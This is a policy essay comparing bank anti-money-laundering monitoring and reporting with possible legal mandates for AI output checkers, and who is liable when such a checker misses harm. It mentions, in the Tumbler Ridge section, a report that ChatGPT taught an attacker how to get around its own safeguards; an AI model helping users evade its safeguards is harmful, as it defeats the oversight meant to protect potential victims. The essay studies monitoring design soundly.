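Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $9,500 in cash on Monday, $9,400 on Wednesday and $9,600 on Friday, then wires $28,000 abroad. Banks must report every cash transaction over $10,000, so money launderers often split their deposits to stay below the limit. The bank's software may have a rule to catch this, such as an alert after three deposits of $9,000 to $10,000 in a week. It may also use a statistical model that compares the account with its own history or with other restaurants' accounts.

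An analyst then reviews the alert. The owner may just have had a good week, and analysts close most alerts at this stage. If the analyst finds no innocent explanation, an investigator at the bank writes a suspicious activity report describing what looked wrong. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), a ruling against TD Bank, states that a bank must report transactions totalling at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they are suspicious. The report is generally due within 30 days of the bank detecting the facts.

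The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 464 agencies can use its search tool, and government users searched the data almost 64 million times that year. The bank is not allowed to tell the restaurant owner about the report, and his money has probably arrived by the time anyone reads it.

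### What the law requires

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations require banks to have internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer, staff training and ongoing checks on customers. They don't prescribe any technology, so a small bank could perhaps monitor its accounts by reading printouts, but a bank with millions of customers needs software.

New York's Part 504, in force since 2017, is more specific. It applies to banks chartered by the state, New York branches of foreign banks, and some other firms, such as money transmitters. These firms must monitor transactions after execution, by hand or automatically, and run a separate filter that stops payments prohibited by US sanctions. They must also test the whole system, including whether data from the bank's other systems reaches the monitor correctly. Each April, the board or a senior officer must certify compliance.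 This makes it harder for executives to plead ignorance. However, Part 504 sets no maximum miss rate, so they certify only that a suitable programme exists.

Federal regulators also advise banks on how to test their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. The new guidance recommends validating a model before its first use, comparing its outputs with what actually happened, and continuing to monitor it. It also recommends that experts with enough independence to be objective and enough standing to force changes challenge the model's design. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors.

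This would be sensible advice for AI checkers too, but banks can't be criticised merely for ignoring it, because the guidance is not enforceable. It also excludes simple rules with no statistical theory behind them and generative AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. A bank that monitors deposits with the three-deposit rule, or uses a language model to read its alerts, would get little specific help from it.

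In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting banks move resources from low-risk to high-risk customers. Under the proposal, once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, which would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury says FinCEN's director would consider whether a bank uses innovative tools such as AI when deciding whether to act against it. This would give banks a reason to adopt AI monitors, although regulators had recently left generative AI out of their advice on validation.

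In 2024 the EU adopted a single anti-money-laundering regulation, most of which is due to apply from July 2027. It requires banks to monitor transactions continuously and lets them use AI, but a person must play a meaningful part in any decision to refuse or drop a customer. The customer can generally ask for an explanation and challenge the decision.

### How many alerts and reports are useful?

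Most figures on this question come from organisations with an interest in the answer. FinCEN runs the reporting system and wants to show that it works. The Bank Policy Institute, which surveyed 19 banks about their work in 2017, lobbies for large American banks that want lighter duties. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, the source of the most quoted cost estimate, sells compliance software. Anthony (2026) wrote *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants the Bank Secrecy Act repealed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has the least at stake.

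regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) summarises one of its audits. The table also uses a GAO audit from 2020.

| Measure | Figure | Produced by |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports, fiscal year 2025 | 4.8 million | FinCEN |
| Cash transaction reports, fiscal year 2025 | 21.5 million | FinCEN |
| Alerts per suspicious activity report, 2017 | about 25 (16 million alerts, 640,000 reports) | Bank Policy Institute |
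| Suspicious activity reports that led police to contact the bank | 4% (median bank) | Bank Policy Institute |
| Cash reports that police opened in FinCEN's portal, 2014–2023 | about 5.4% | GAO, quoted by regreport.info |
| Tax authority's criminal investigations that began with a report of any kind, 2025 | 11.7% | The tax authority, quoted by FinCEN |
| Annual compliance cost, all institutions | $59 billion | LexisNexis, quoted by Anthony |
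| Compliance cost at 11 banks, 2018 | 0.4–2.4% of operating expenses | GAO |

The survey of 19 banks suggests that about 96% of alerts were false. The real share is probably somewhat lower, because several alerts can feed into one report and analysts may close some alerts that were right. Banks rarely learn which customers were criminals, so nobody can calculate the actual false-positive rate, let alone the miss rate.

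The 4% for police contact probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can read a report in the database without calling the bank. The GAO figure of 5.4% has a different problem, because it covers cash reports, which banks file for amounts above $10,000 whether or not they suspect anything. The GAO calculated that if this threshold had risen with inflation since 1972, it would have been $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer of these reports. A fixed threshold in a law on AI checkers could become outdated much faster.

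Anthony's headline exaggerates the failure by comparing 28.7 million reports with an estimated 275 investigations. The 28.7 million includes reports of every type, but he appears to have counted only the tax authority's investigations that began with a suspicious activity report. Counting those that began with any type of report would give about 308. He also leaves out investigations opened by the FBI and other agencies, because FinCEN doesn't publish how many of those began with a report.

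But he is right that FinCEN should publish more. GAO found in 2022 that law enforcement gave FinCEN only limited data on how it used the reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). As a result, banks get too little feedback to improve their programmes, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*. After half a century of compulsory reporting, banks that want to retrain their monitors still mostly can't find out which of their past reports were useful.

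The cost figures measure different things. The LexisNexis estimate covers spending on financial crime compliance in general, and the company benefits if the problem looks expensive. GAO's sample of 11 banks is too small to give a national total, but in the sample, compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and less than 1% at the three largest. A uniform duty to run AI checkers could similarly cost small deployers proportionally more, unless they could rent a checker from the developer.

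### Why banks report too much

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built the first formal model of money laundering enforcement to explain how more reports can give the authorities less information. In the model, a bank sees an informative but imperfect signal about each payment. Monitoring and reporting cost the bank money. The government fines it for failing to report a payment that is later proved to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer. Investigators see only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the payment looked.

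Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments, of which 100 are laundering. Its monitor is right 90% of the time, so it flags 90 of the laundering payments and 990 of the innocent ones. Of the 8,920 payments it doesn't flag, 10 are laundering. Monitoring costs $1 per payment, and each report costs $50. The authorities have a one-in-ten chance of discovering any laundering that the bank didn't report.

If the bank doesn't report a payment that looks innocent, its chance of being fined is 10/8,920 × 1/10, or one in 8,920. Filing a report costs $50, so the bank saves money by reporting even innocent-looking payments once the fine exceeds 8,920 × $50, or $446,000. A similar calculation shows that if the fine is below about $7,100, the bank would rather risk it than monitor at all. The last column assumes that investigators have time to examine 500 payments and choose them from the reports if there are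 any.

| Fine for each missed case | What the bank reports | Laundering as a share of reports | Laundering cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $7,100 | Nothing | – | 5 |
| $7,100 to $446,000 | The 1,080 suspicious payments | 8.3% | 42 |
| Above $446,000 | All 10,000 payments | 1% | 5 |

With the highest fine, the bank reports everyone, so its reports help investigators no more than choosing payments at random would. Takáts therefore recommends lower fines, or a fee for each report. In this example, a fee of $50 would double the cost of filing and raise the upper limit to $892,000. He also concludes that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government investigates serious crimes more thoroughly and so is already more likely to catch a bank that failed to report one.

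The American evidence fits the model but doesn't prove it. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and banks filed many more reports, while money laundering prosecutions declined after 1999. Prosecutors' priorities also changed after the attacks of September 2001, so the fines may not have caused the decline. But banks did file defensive reports. Regulators complained about them, and Takáts mentions that a bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

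Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared inspected banks, before and after their inspections, with banks that weren't inspected at the time. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality ones, which suggests that the banks had been reporting too little. In the model's terms, Italy was probably still below the point at which more pressure makes reports less useful. An AI law could also start below that point, but legislators would have trouble telling when they had gone beyond it.

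AI companies could partly avoid the problem because their classifiers already produce scores. If each report included a well-calibrated score, investigators could start with the most suspicious cases, so extra reports would do less damage. But current guard models often give overconfident scores, and a company that feared a fine might report everyone as high-risk.

### A monitor that missed most transactions

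In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to money laundering conspiracy and agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), a Justice Department announcement, parts of the bank's anti-money-laundering programme "appeared adequate on paper". But between January 2018 and April 2024, its automated monitor did not examine 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. The 92% refers to the number of transactions, and the share by value was 74%, according to the International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence*.

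The bank had installed its monitor in 2008 with ready-made rules from the vendor, without considering whether they suited its products. The system lacked the codes it needed to recognise 98% of domestic ACH transfers, which Americans use for wages and bills. Staff proposed a rule for these transfers in 2012, but a senior manager rejected it. Later internal assessments wrongly stated that the system covered ACH transfers. According to FinCEN, the assessments were wrong because the bank never tested which types of transaction reached the monitor.

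Managers had a financial reason not to look for additional suspicious transactions, because they worked under what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm". Its analysts already had a backlog of alerts between 2016 and 2019. In 2023, the bank compared the old monitor with its replacement and estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to handle the extra alerts.

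The bank also did not always act on what it did see. During the pandemic, an analyst flagged a supposed clothing company that was moving $8 million to $20 million in cash each quarter. The officer in charge responded only by asking to receive the report quarterly instead of monthly. Prosecutors later charged Da Ying Sze, a man connected to the company, over an illegal money transfer network. Bank employees who processed the network's deposits had accepted gift cards worth more than $57,000, a problem that better software might not have solved.

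Most of the unmonitored $18.3 trillion was presumably legitimate. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank, which is under 0.004% of that sum. An inspector who examined a few hundred unmonitored payments at random would probably have found no laundering. The inspector could far more easily have compared the bank's total number of transactions with the number its monitor had checked.

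New York's rule requires tests of this kind, but it doesn't apply to federally chartered banks such as TD. An AI law could likewise require companies to compare the outputs a service produces with those its checker reads. The gap might be large where a company leaves a checker out of one of its products, as OpenAI does with its agent monitor in one programming interface. The comparison needs only two logs, and nobody has to decide which outputs are harmful.

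### Customers who cost too much to check

Banks can also avoid the cost of monitoring risky customers by refusing to serve them, which the industry calls de-risking. Suppose a money transfer shop used by migrant workers brings a bank $5,000 a year in fees, but reviewing the alerts on its transactions costs $8,000 in analysts' time. The bank loses $3,000 a year by keeping the shop as a customer, even if the shop has never done anything wrong.

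In a 2018 audit, the US Government Accountability Office estimated from a survey that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because such customers drew heightened regulatory scrutiny. The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor in such decisions, and that compliance costs were part of the calculation. The customers affected included small money transfer firms and charities working in war zones. Some of the refused customers may have been criminals, but the banks had little reason to investigate which ones were.

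People who lose an account may also struggle to learn why, because the bank can't reveal that it filed a report. In September 2026, American regulators clarified that banks may tell customers a closure relates to suspected fraud and ask about their transactions, as long as they don't disclose the report. The law already allowed this, so banks had apparently been staying silent out of caution.

AI companies would have an even stronger reason than banks to drop users. A single review by an employee could cost more than a free account earns in a year. If a law punished companies for keeping dangerous users but not for excluding harmless ones, they would probably close many flagged accounts without a review. Crime novelists and people who talk about suicidal thoughts would be more likely than most to lose access. The EU's requirement that a person take part in decisions to drop bank customers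 would be a useful model, though expensive for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

### What the regime does well

The best argument for compulsory reporting is that the records help investigators later. In 88.6% of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened in 2025, the main suspect already appeared in at least one report. The FBI linked 47.6% of its active investigations in one organised-crime drug programme to such reports. In GAO's 2020 audit, 72% of the investigators surveyed at six federal agencies had used the reports in the previous few years.

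Some of these links mean little, because a drug dealer who runs a car wash will appear in cash reports for the same reason as every honest car wash owner. The FBI's figure also doesn't show that a report changed the outcome. Anthony argues that if the records mostly help after the police suspect someone, the police could get them from the bank with a warrant. That would protect privacy better, but the police would first have to know which bank to ask. With a central database, they can find the bank, as well as accounts that the suspect has since closed.

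Reports from many institutions can also reveal patterns that a single bank can't see. In September 2026, FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 reports that identified about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity linked to digital investment scams. More than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to share information with one another about suspected laundering. AI companies could benefit from similar arrangements, because a person seeking help with a weapon can split the request among several services so that no part looks alarming on its own.

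Deterrence is harder to measure because crimes that were prevented can't be counted. Takáts cites estimates that professional launderers charge 5–15% of the money they handle. Monitoring probably explains part of that price, because criminals would have less need for professionals if they could deposit their cash without being questioned. It raises the cost of crime, though most criminals can evidently still afford to launder their money.

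Supporters can also point out that regulators caught TD Bank. FinCEN alone fined it $1.3 billion, and other banks will have noticed. But FinCEN had already penalised TD in 2013 for failing to report a fraud, and the largest gaps in the bank's monitor remained for about another decade. Auditors can expose a weak monitor only if they check what it covers, not just whether the bank has one.

### When an AI company flags a person

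AI companies already have to decide when to report a user. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", and members of its safety team had recommended telling the Canadian authorities, according to the newsletter AI Governance Lead (2026). OpenAI closed the account but didn't contact the police. It later said it had not seen the credible and imminent threat that its policy then required before contacting them.

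In this case, the checker worked. The failure was in the decision about what to do next, so a law that only required OpenAI to run a checker would not have changed the outcome.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police, could have prevented the attack (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*). OpenAI could have made that call about eight months before the shooting, but the court would have to consider whether the police would have acted on it and whether that would have been enough. The American journalist who revealed some of the conversations found that ChatGPT had also taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

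Canada had no binding AI law at the time of the attack because a proposed one had lapsed in January 2025. The province's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, which the company is challenging (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). None of these steps creates a duty to report flagged users, but the lawsuit already gives companies a reason to report more of them.

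This is close to the situation in Takáts's model. A company may face lawsuits, public anger and perhaps criminal charges if it fails to report a future killer, but it usually faces no penalty for reporting an angry teenager who would never have hurt anyone. Because real attackers are so rare, most reports would be false. Police would then visit many harmless people, some of them in a mental health crisis, and might have less time for the few who are dangerous.

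A reporting duty for AI companies would also need a different recipient from the one banks use. A suspicious activity report can stay in a database until someone searches for the customer's name, and still help convict a launderer years later. A report about a planned shooting is useful only if someone reads it promptly, can tell how serious it is, and knows which local police force to call. Canada would have to pay for staff to do this as well as require the reports.

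## Who is liable when a required checker misses something?

A law that requires a checker doesn't by itself settle who pays when the checker fails. In most American states, a company that obeyed the law could still lose in court, and one that ignored it could win by showing that the required checker would have missed the same output. Legislatures can loosen or tighten these rules. A bill in Illinois would excuse some AI developers that publish safety plans, while one in New Jersey would make chatbot companies pay for injuries even if they had been careful.

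No court appears to have ruled on who is liable when an AI checker misses something, so lawyers would have to argue from older cases about tugboats, pacemakers and poisonous mushrooms.

Suppose a 68-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a pharmacy chain's chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. Together, the drugs can cause serious bleeding, but the chatbot tells her that an ordinary dose is fine. A checker certified to catch dangerous drug advice scores the answer just below its blocking threshold and lets it through. She takes ibuprofen for ten days and is hospitalized with stomach bleeding. The pharmacy chain is the deployer, an AI company developed the model, and a third company supplied the checker.

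### If no law required the checker

The woman would probably sue the pharmacy first, for negligence. She would have to prove that it owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused the bleeding, and what the injury cost her. The pharmacy would be unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the chatbot. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California has since barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the injury autonomously, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation*.

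The pharmacy would have a better argument if its competitors used the same checker or none at all, but that wouldn't be enough to avoid liability. In 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* each lost a coal barge in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

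Hand later suggested that a careful company would take the precautions that cost less than the harm they can be expected to prevent. If the pharmacy's chatbot has a 10% chance each year of causing a $1 million injury, the expected harm is $100,000 a year. A checker that catches 60% of dangerous answers would prevent $60,000 of that. The pharmacy would be careless to leave the checker out if running it cost $25,000 a year, including the cost of false alarms, but not if it cost $80,000. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody would have such exact figures.

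The pharmacy did have a checker, so the woman would have to show that it should have done more. Its pharmacists probably already use software that looks up drug interactions, and she could argue that connecting the chatbot to the same database would have been cheap.

She would also have to prove that the extra precaution would probably have saved her. That should be easy for the database, because the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen is well known. It is harder for a classifier, because if a better one catches only 45% of dangerous drug advice, it would probably have missed this answer too. But if the pharmacy kept the conversation, an expert can run it through the better classifier to check whether it catches the answer, provided that the version on sale at the time still exists.

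She could also sue the developer under product liability law, which allows an injured person to sue over a defective product, often without proving carelessness. American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway allowed product claims about the design of the app but not about the ideas expressed in it. That distinction could hurt the woman's case, because her injury came from a false statement. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to investigate their accuracy. The woman would reply that a publisher prints what an author wrote, while the developer's own software composed the advice.

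The checker's supplier is the hardest to sue. Its contract is with the pharmacy, not with the woman in this case, who has probably never heard of it. In 1969, a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval the shoes carried, but that woman had bought the shoes because of the seal. Many states accept another rule that would help the woman in this case more. Under that rule, a company that takes on a safety service for someone else can owe a duty to the people the service protects, for example if its client relied on the service and dropped another safeguard. Her claim against the supplier would be stronger if the pharmacy had stopped having pharmacists review the chatbot's answers because it trusted the checker.

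### If the pharmacy obeyed a mandate

Now suppose a state law requires pharmacies to run a certified checker on every chatbot answer, and the pharmacy complied. In most states, obeying a safety law is evidence of care, but a jury can still find that a careful company would have done more. The woman could make the same argument about the interaction database, but the pharmacy would have a much better reply because the state had approved its method.

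Some laws make compliance a full defence. From 1996 until 2024, people in Michigan generally couldn't sue a drug company over an FDA-approved drug that met the terms of its approval.

Federal law can have the same effect through pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, including the law that injured people sue under. Two Supreme Court cases about medical devices show that whether injured people can sue may depend on the kind of review the government did. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr had needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had let Medtronic sell it because it was substantially equivalent to an older device. The Court allowed her to sue, partly because this review compared devices and didn't require any particular safe design. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The catheter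 had gone through the FDA's strictest review, which took about 1,200 hours on average, compared with 20 hours for an equivalence review. The Court held that federal law barred his claims because the statute forbids states from adding their own device "requirements", and the Court counted a jury's verdict as a requirement.

*Riegel* still lets patients sue a manufacturer for breaking the federal rules, as long as state law imposes the same duty. Under a similar clause in a federal AI law, the woman could sue if the pharmacy had raised the checker's threshold above the approved setting, but not if the approved setting was itself too high.

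A federal rule that offers a choice of safeguards can also block claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a suit over a car without a driver's airbag because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. A federal law that deliberately let companies choose between checkers and other safeguards might stop an injured user from arguing that a company should have chosen a checker.

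Congress has considered overriding state AI laws several times this year. A House draft in June proposed doing so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In September, senators were discussing a draft that would override state AI laws and impose a federal duty of care (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)). The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). After *Riegel*, a clause that overrides state "requirements" could also end lawsuits like the woman's, unless Congress expressly preserves them.

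### If the pharmacy ignored the mandate

Suppose instead that the pharmacy bought the certified checker but never connected it to its mobile app, where the woman asked her question. TD Bank similarly left most of its transactions unmonitored.

In many states, breaking a safety law counts as carelessness in itself, a doctrine called negligence per se. There, the woman would no longer have to persuade a jury that a careful pharmacy would have used a checker. California is slightly more lenient and presumes carelessness unless the company can justify or excuse the violation. Some other states treat the violation only as evidence of carelessness.

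The law must also have been meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In *Gorris v Scott*, an English case from 1874, a ship carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Their owner lost the case because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading. Twelve American states now require chatbots to detect suicidal users. Such a law would therefore be of little use to someone injured by bad advice about ibuprofen.

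She would still have to prove that the pharmacy's failure to use the checker caused her harm, and the pharmacy could avoid liability on this point. In this example, the certified checker lets the answer through, so the pharmacy could run the conversation through it afterwards and show that obeying the law would have made no difference. The worse a required checker is, the less a company risks in lawsuits by not using it, although the state could still fine the company.

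| Defendant | No mandate | Mandate obeyed | Mandate ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy (deployer) | A careful pharmacy would have done more, and this would have stopped the answer | The same, but the pharmacy can point to its compliance; no claim if the law makes compliance a full defence | The law was meant to prevent this kind of harm, and the required checker would have stopped the answer |
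| AI company (developer) | It designed the model carelessly, or the model is a defective product | Mostly the same; the pharmacy's compliance helps the developer little | The same, unless the mandate also applied to the developer |
| Checker's supplier | It owed users a duty and did its work carelessly | The same, but its certificate counts in its favour | Usually no claim, because its checker never saw the answer |

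The table shows what the woman would have to prove under American law. In each case, her damages could shrink if she had ignored a warning on the ibuprofen packet.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 and should make the woman's case easier. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defect even if it wasn't careless. If the pharmacy sells or gives away the chatbot under its own name, it may count as the manufacturer. The developer and the checker's supplier can also be liable for defective components.

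Without a mandate, she has to prove that the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court can order the companies to disclose evidence, and if they refuse, it presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if she shows that one is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex.

If the pharmacy broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court presumes the chatbot was defective. It also presumes that a defect caused the injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind. The pharmacy can rebut both presumptions, perhaps by showing that the required checker would have passed the answer. But the pharmacy would have to produce that evidence, whereas in America the woman would have to prove that the checker would not have passed it.

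If the pharmacy obeyed the rule, the presumption doesn't arise, but she can still try to prove a defect. The directive gives manufacturers a defence for defects caused by complying with legal requirements. This probably wouldn't help the pharmacy, because no law required the chatbot to approve ibuprofen or prevented the pharmacy from adding a better check. The defence fits wrongful blocking better. If a law prescribed a list of forbidden words, and the filter therefore deleted a warning about bleeding, the pharmacy could argue that the law caused the defect.

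In Europe, too, it is unclear whether bad advice can be a defect. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper's health tip that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed it had a toxic reaction, but the Court held that the mistake didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise excludes information such as the contents of an e-book. A chatbot's answer is also information, but the software produces it, so a court could reasonably treat a dangerous answer as a malfunction.

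### Safe harbours that replace a court's judgment

A safe harbour shifts attention from the company's conduct to the state's standard. If the checker passed the official test, the woman loses her case, and her complaint is then with whoever wrote the test, whom she usually can't sue. The same has happened outside AI under Michigan's drug law and, since *Riegel*, with medical devices. Since 2018, Ohio has also given companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence to some data breach claims.

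Lawmakers have started, on a small scale, to offer AI companies legal protection in return for safeguards. Utah gives suppliers of mental-health chatbots an affirmative defence, which the supplier has to prove, if they keep proper documentation and have a detailed policy on safeguards. A Kansas bill, HB 2671, is closer to a checker mandate. It would require chatbots to monitor for suicidal thoughts and give companies that comply a safe harbour, according to the bill database Legiplex.

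The most disputed proposal is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, which OpenAI backed in April. A developer of a frontier model would not be liable for "critical harms" if it hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or through an agreement with a federal agency. The bill concerns mass-casualty events, so it wouldn't affect the woman's case. The protection also doesn't depend on how well the safeguards work, so the bill's requirements are much weaker than the FDA's strictest review. Elena Gurevich, a lawyer quoted by PPC Land, complained that such a law would reduce liability to "compliance rituals".

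SB 3444 went to the Senate's AI and social media panel in February (Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026)), and experts told Fortune (2026) in April that it was unlikely to pass. AI companies don't all want the same protection. Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would make developers liable if their model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

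The term "safe harbour" can also mean something much narrower. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a provision that lets developers comply with the state's new law by following a designated equivalent regime. California and New York also allow this. The provision saves developers from repeating the same work for each state, but it doesn't by itself protect them from liability to an injured user.

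### Contracts that move the cost to a supplier

The pharmacy could ask the checker's supplier for an indemnity, a promise to cover the pharmacy's losses if someone sues over a miss. The woman's case would stay the same, but the supplier would end up paying.

Such promises already exist for copyright. Since 2023, Microsoft has offered to defend business customers who are sued over the output of its Copilot assistants, provided they use the built-in content filters. A customer who switches off the filters loses the protection, so the contract works like a private mandate. But copyright claims are about money, and a supplier would be taking a much larger risk if it promised to cover every injury that its checker failed to prevent.

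Software suppliers more often limit their own liability, commonly to what the customer paid in the past year. If the pharmacy pays $30,000 a year for its checker and the woman wins $600,000, this cap would leave the pharmacy to pay at least $570,000. A mandate could make such terms harder to refuse, because the pharmacy would have to buy from one of a few certified suppliers. Free guard models offer no better protection, since their licences usually disclaim all warranties.

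Under the EU's new directive, companies can share the cost of liability among themselves, but no contract can reduce what they owe the injured person. The manufacturer of the whole product can also agree in advance not to seek repayment from a small software company whose component is defective. A start-up that sells checkers would be wise to ask for that clause.

### Reviewers who take the blame

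A mandate could also require a person to review uncertain answers. Suppose the checker had flagged the ibuprofen answer and sent it to a pharmacist with 600 answers to review in an eight-hour day, or 48 seconds for each. If she approved it, the company could present the injury as her mistake. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

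There are no reports of a human reviewer being blamed for something an AI checker missed, but something similar happened with a self-driving car. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was partly at fault, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But her job was to watch a system that rarely required her to intervene, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

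The US Treasury fined Thomas Haider, MoneyGram's former chief compliance officer, $1 million in 2014 over failures in the company's anti-money-laundering programme. He settled for $250,000 in 2017. Haider had authority over the programme, so holding him responsible made more sense than blaming an analyst working through a queue of alerts.

The pharmacist would rarely have to pay the woman's damages herself, because American employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work. She would be more likely to lose her job or her licence. A law requiring human review could protect her by also limiting how many answers she has to review, but no chatbot law passed so far appears to do this.

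### How the law protects banks that report

Since 1992, American law has protected banks from lawsuits over the suspicious activity reports they file. A customer can't sue the bank for reporting him or for keeping the report secret, even if he did nothing wrong. Courts disagree about whether the bank must have acted in good faith. A federal appeals court in Atlanta ruled in 1997 that the bank needs a good-faith suspicion, but another in New York held in 1999 that the statute doesn't require one.

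The protection applies only to reporting, so regulators can still fine a bank for a report it failed to file. Victims of a crime the bank missed usually can't sue it under the Bank Secrecy Act, because courts have held that the Act gives them no right to sue. When TD Bank's monitor failed, the bank paid the penalties to the government.

The same rule would protect AI companies that mistakenly report a user to the police. It would also remove one of the few deterrents to reporting too much, which banks already tend to do. A better rule would protect companies that had reasonable grounds for suspicion and let wrongly accused users sue companies that did not.

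The White House seems to want a different kind of protection. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the software company Emergent's site, describes a task force that urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. Companies would be reporting on their own failures rather than on their customers. These reports could reveal misses that nobody outside the company would otherwise hear about, which makes some leniency easier to justify.

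### Liability regardless of care

New Jersey's A5607 takes the opposite approach to a safe harbour. A chatbot would count as a product, and its provider would have a duty to ensure that using it doesn't injure a user, according to the bill's official statement, reprinted in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (Pizarro, 2026). Providers could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care, and the bill covers general-purpose and customer-service chatbots as well as companion ones (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*).

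The woman could therefore sue both the pharmacy and the developer without proving that either was careless. The certified checker would be no defence. She would still have to prove that the answer caused her bleeding.

It is less clear whether she would also have to prove a defect. Product liability normally requires one, which is why a carmaker doesn't pay for every crash. A5607 is based on a model bill by three advocacy groups, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), which makes a provider liable for "any injury it caused a user through the use of its chatbot". The *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), introduced in February, uses almost the same words. Read literally, neither text requires a defect. But both also call chatbots products for the purposes of product liability, and a court could use that to require one. The model bill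 also preserves existing defences, so a company could presumably still argue that the user was partly at fault.

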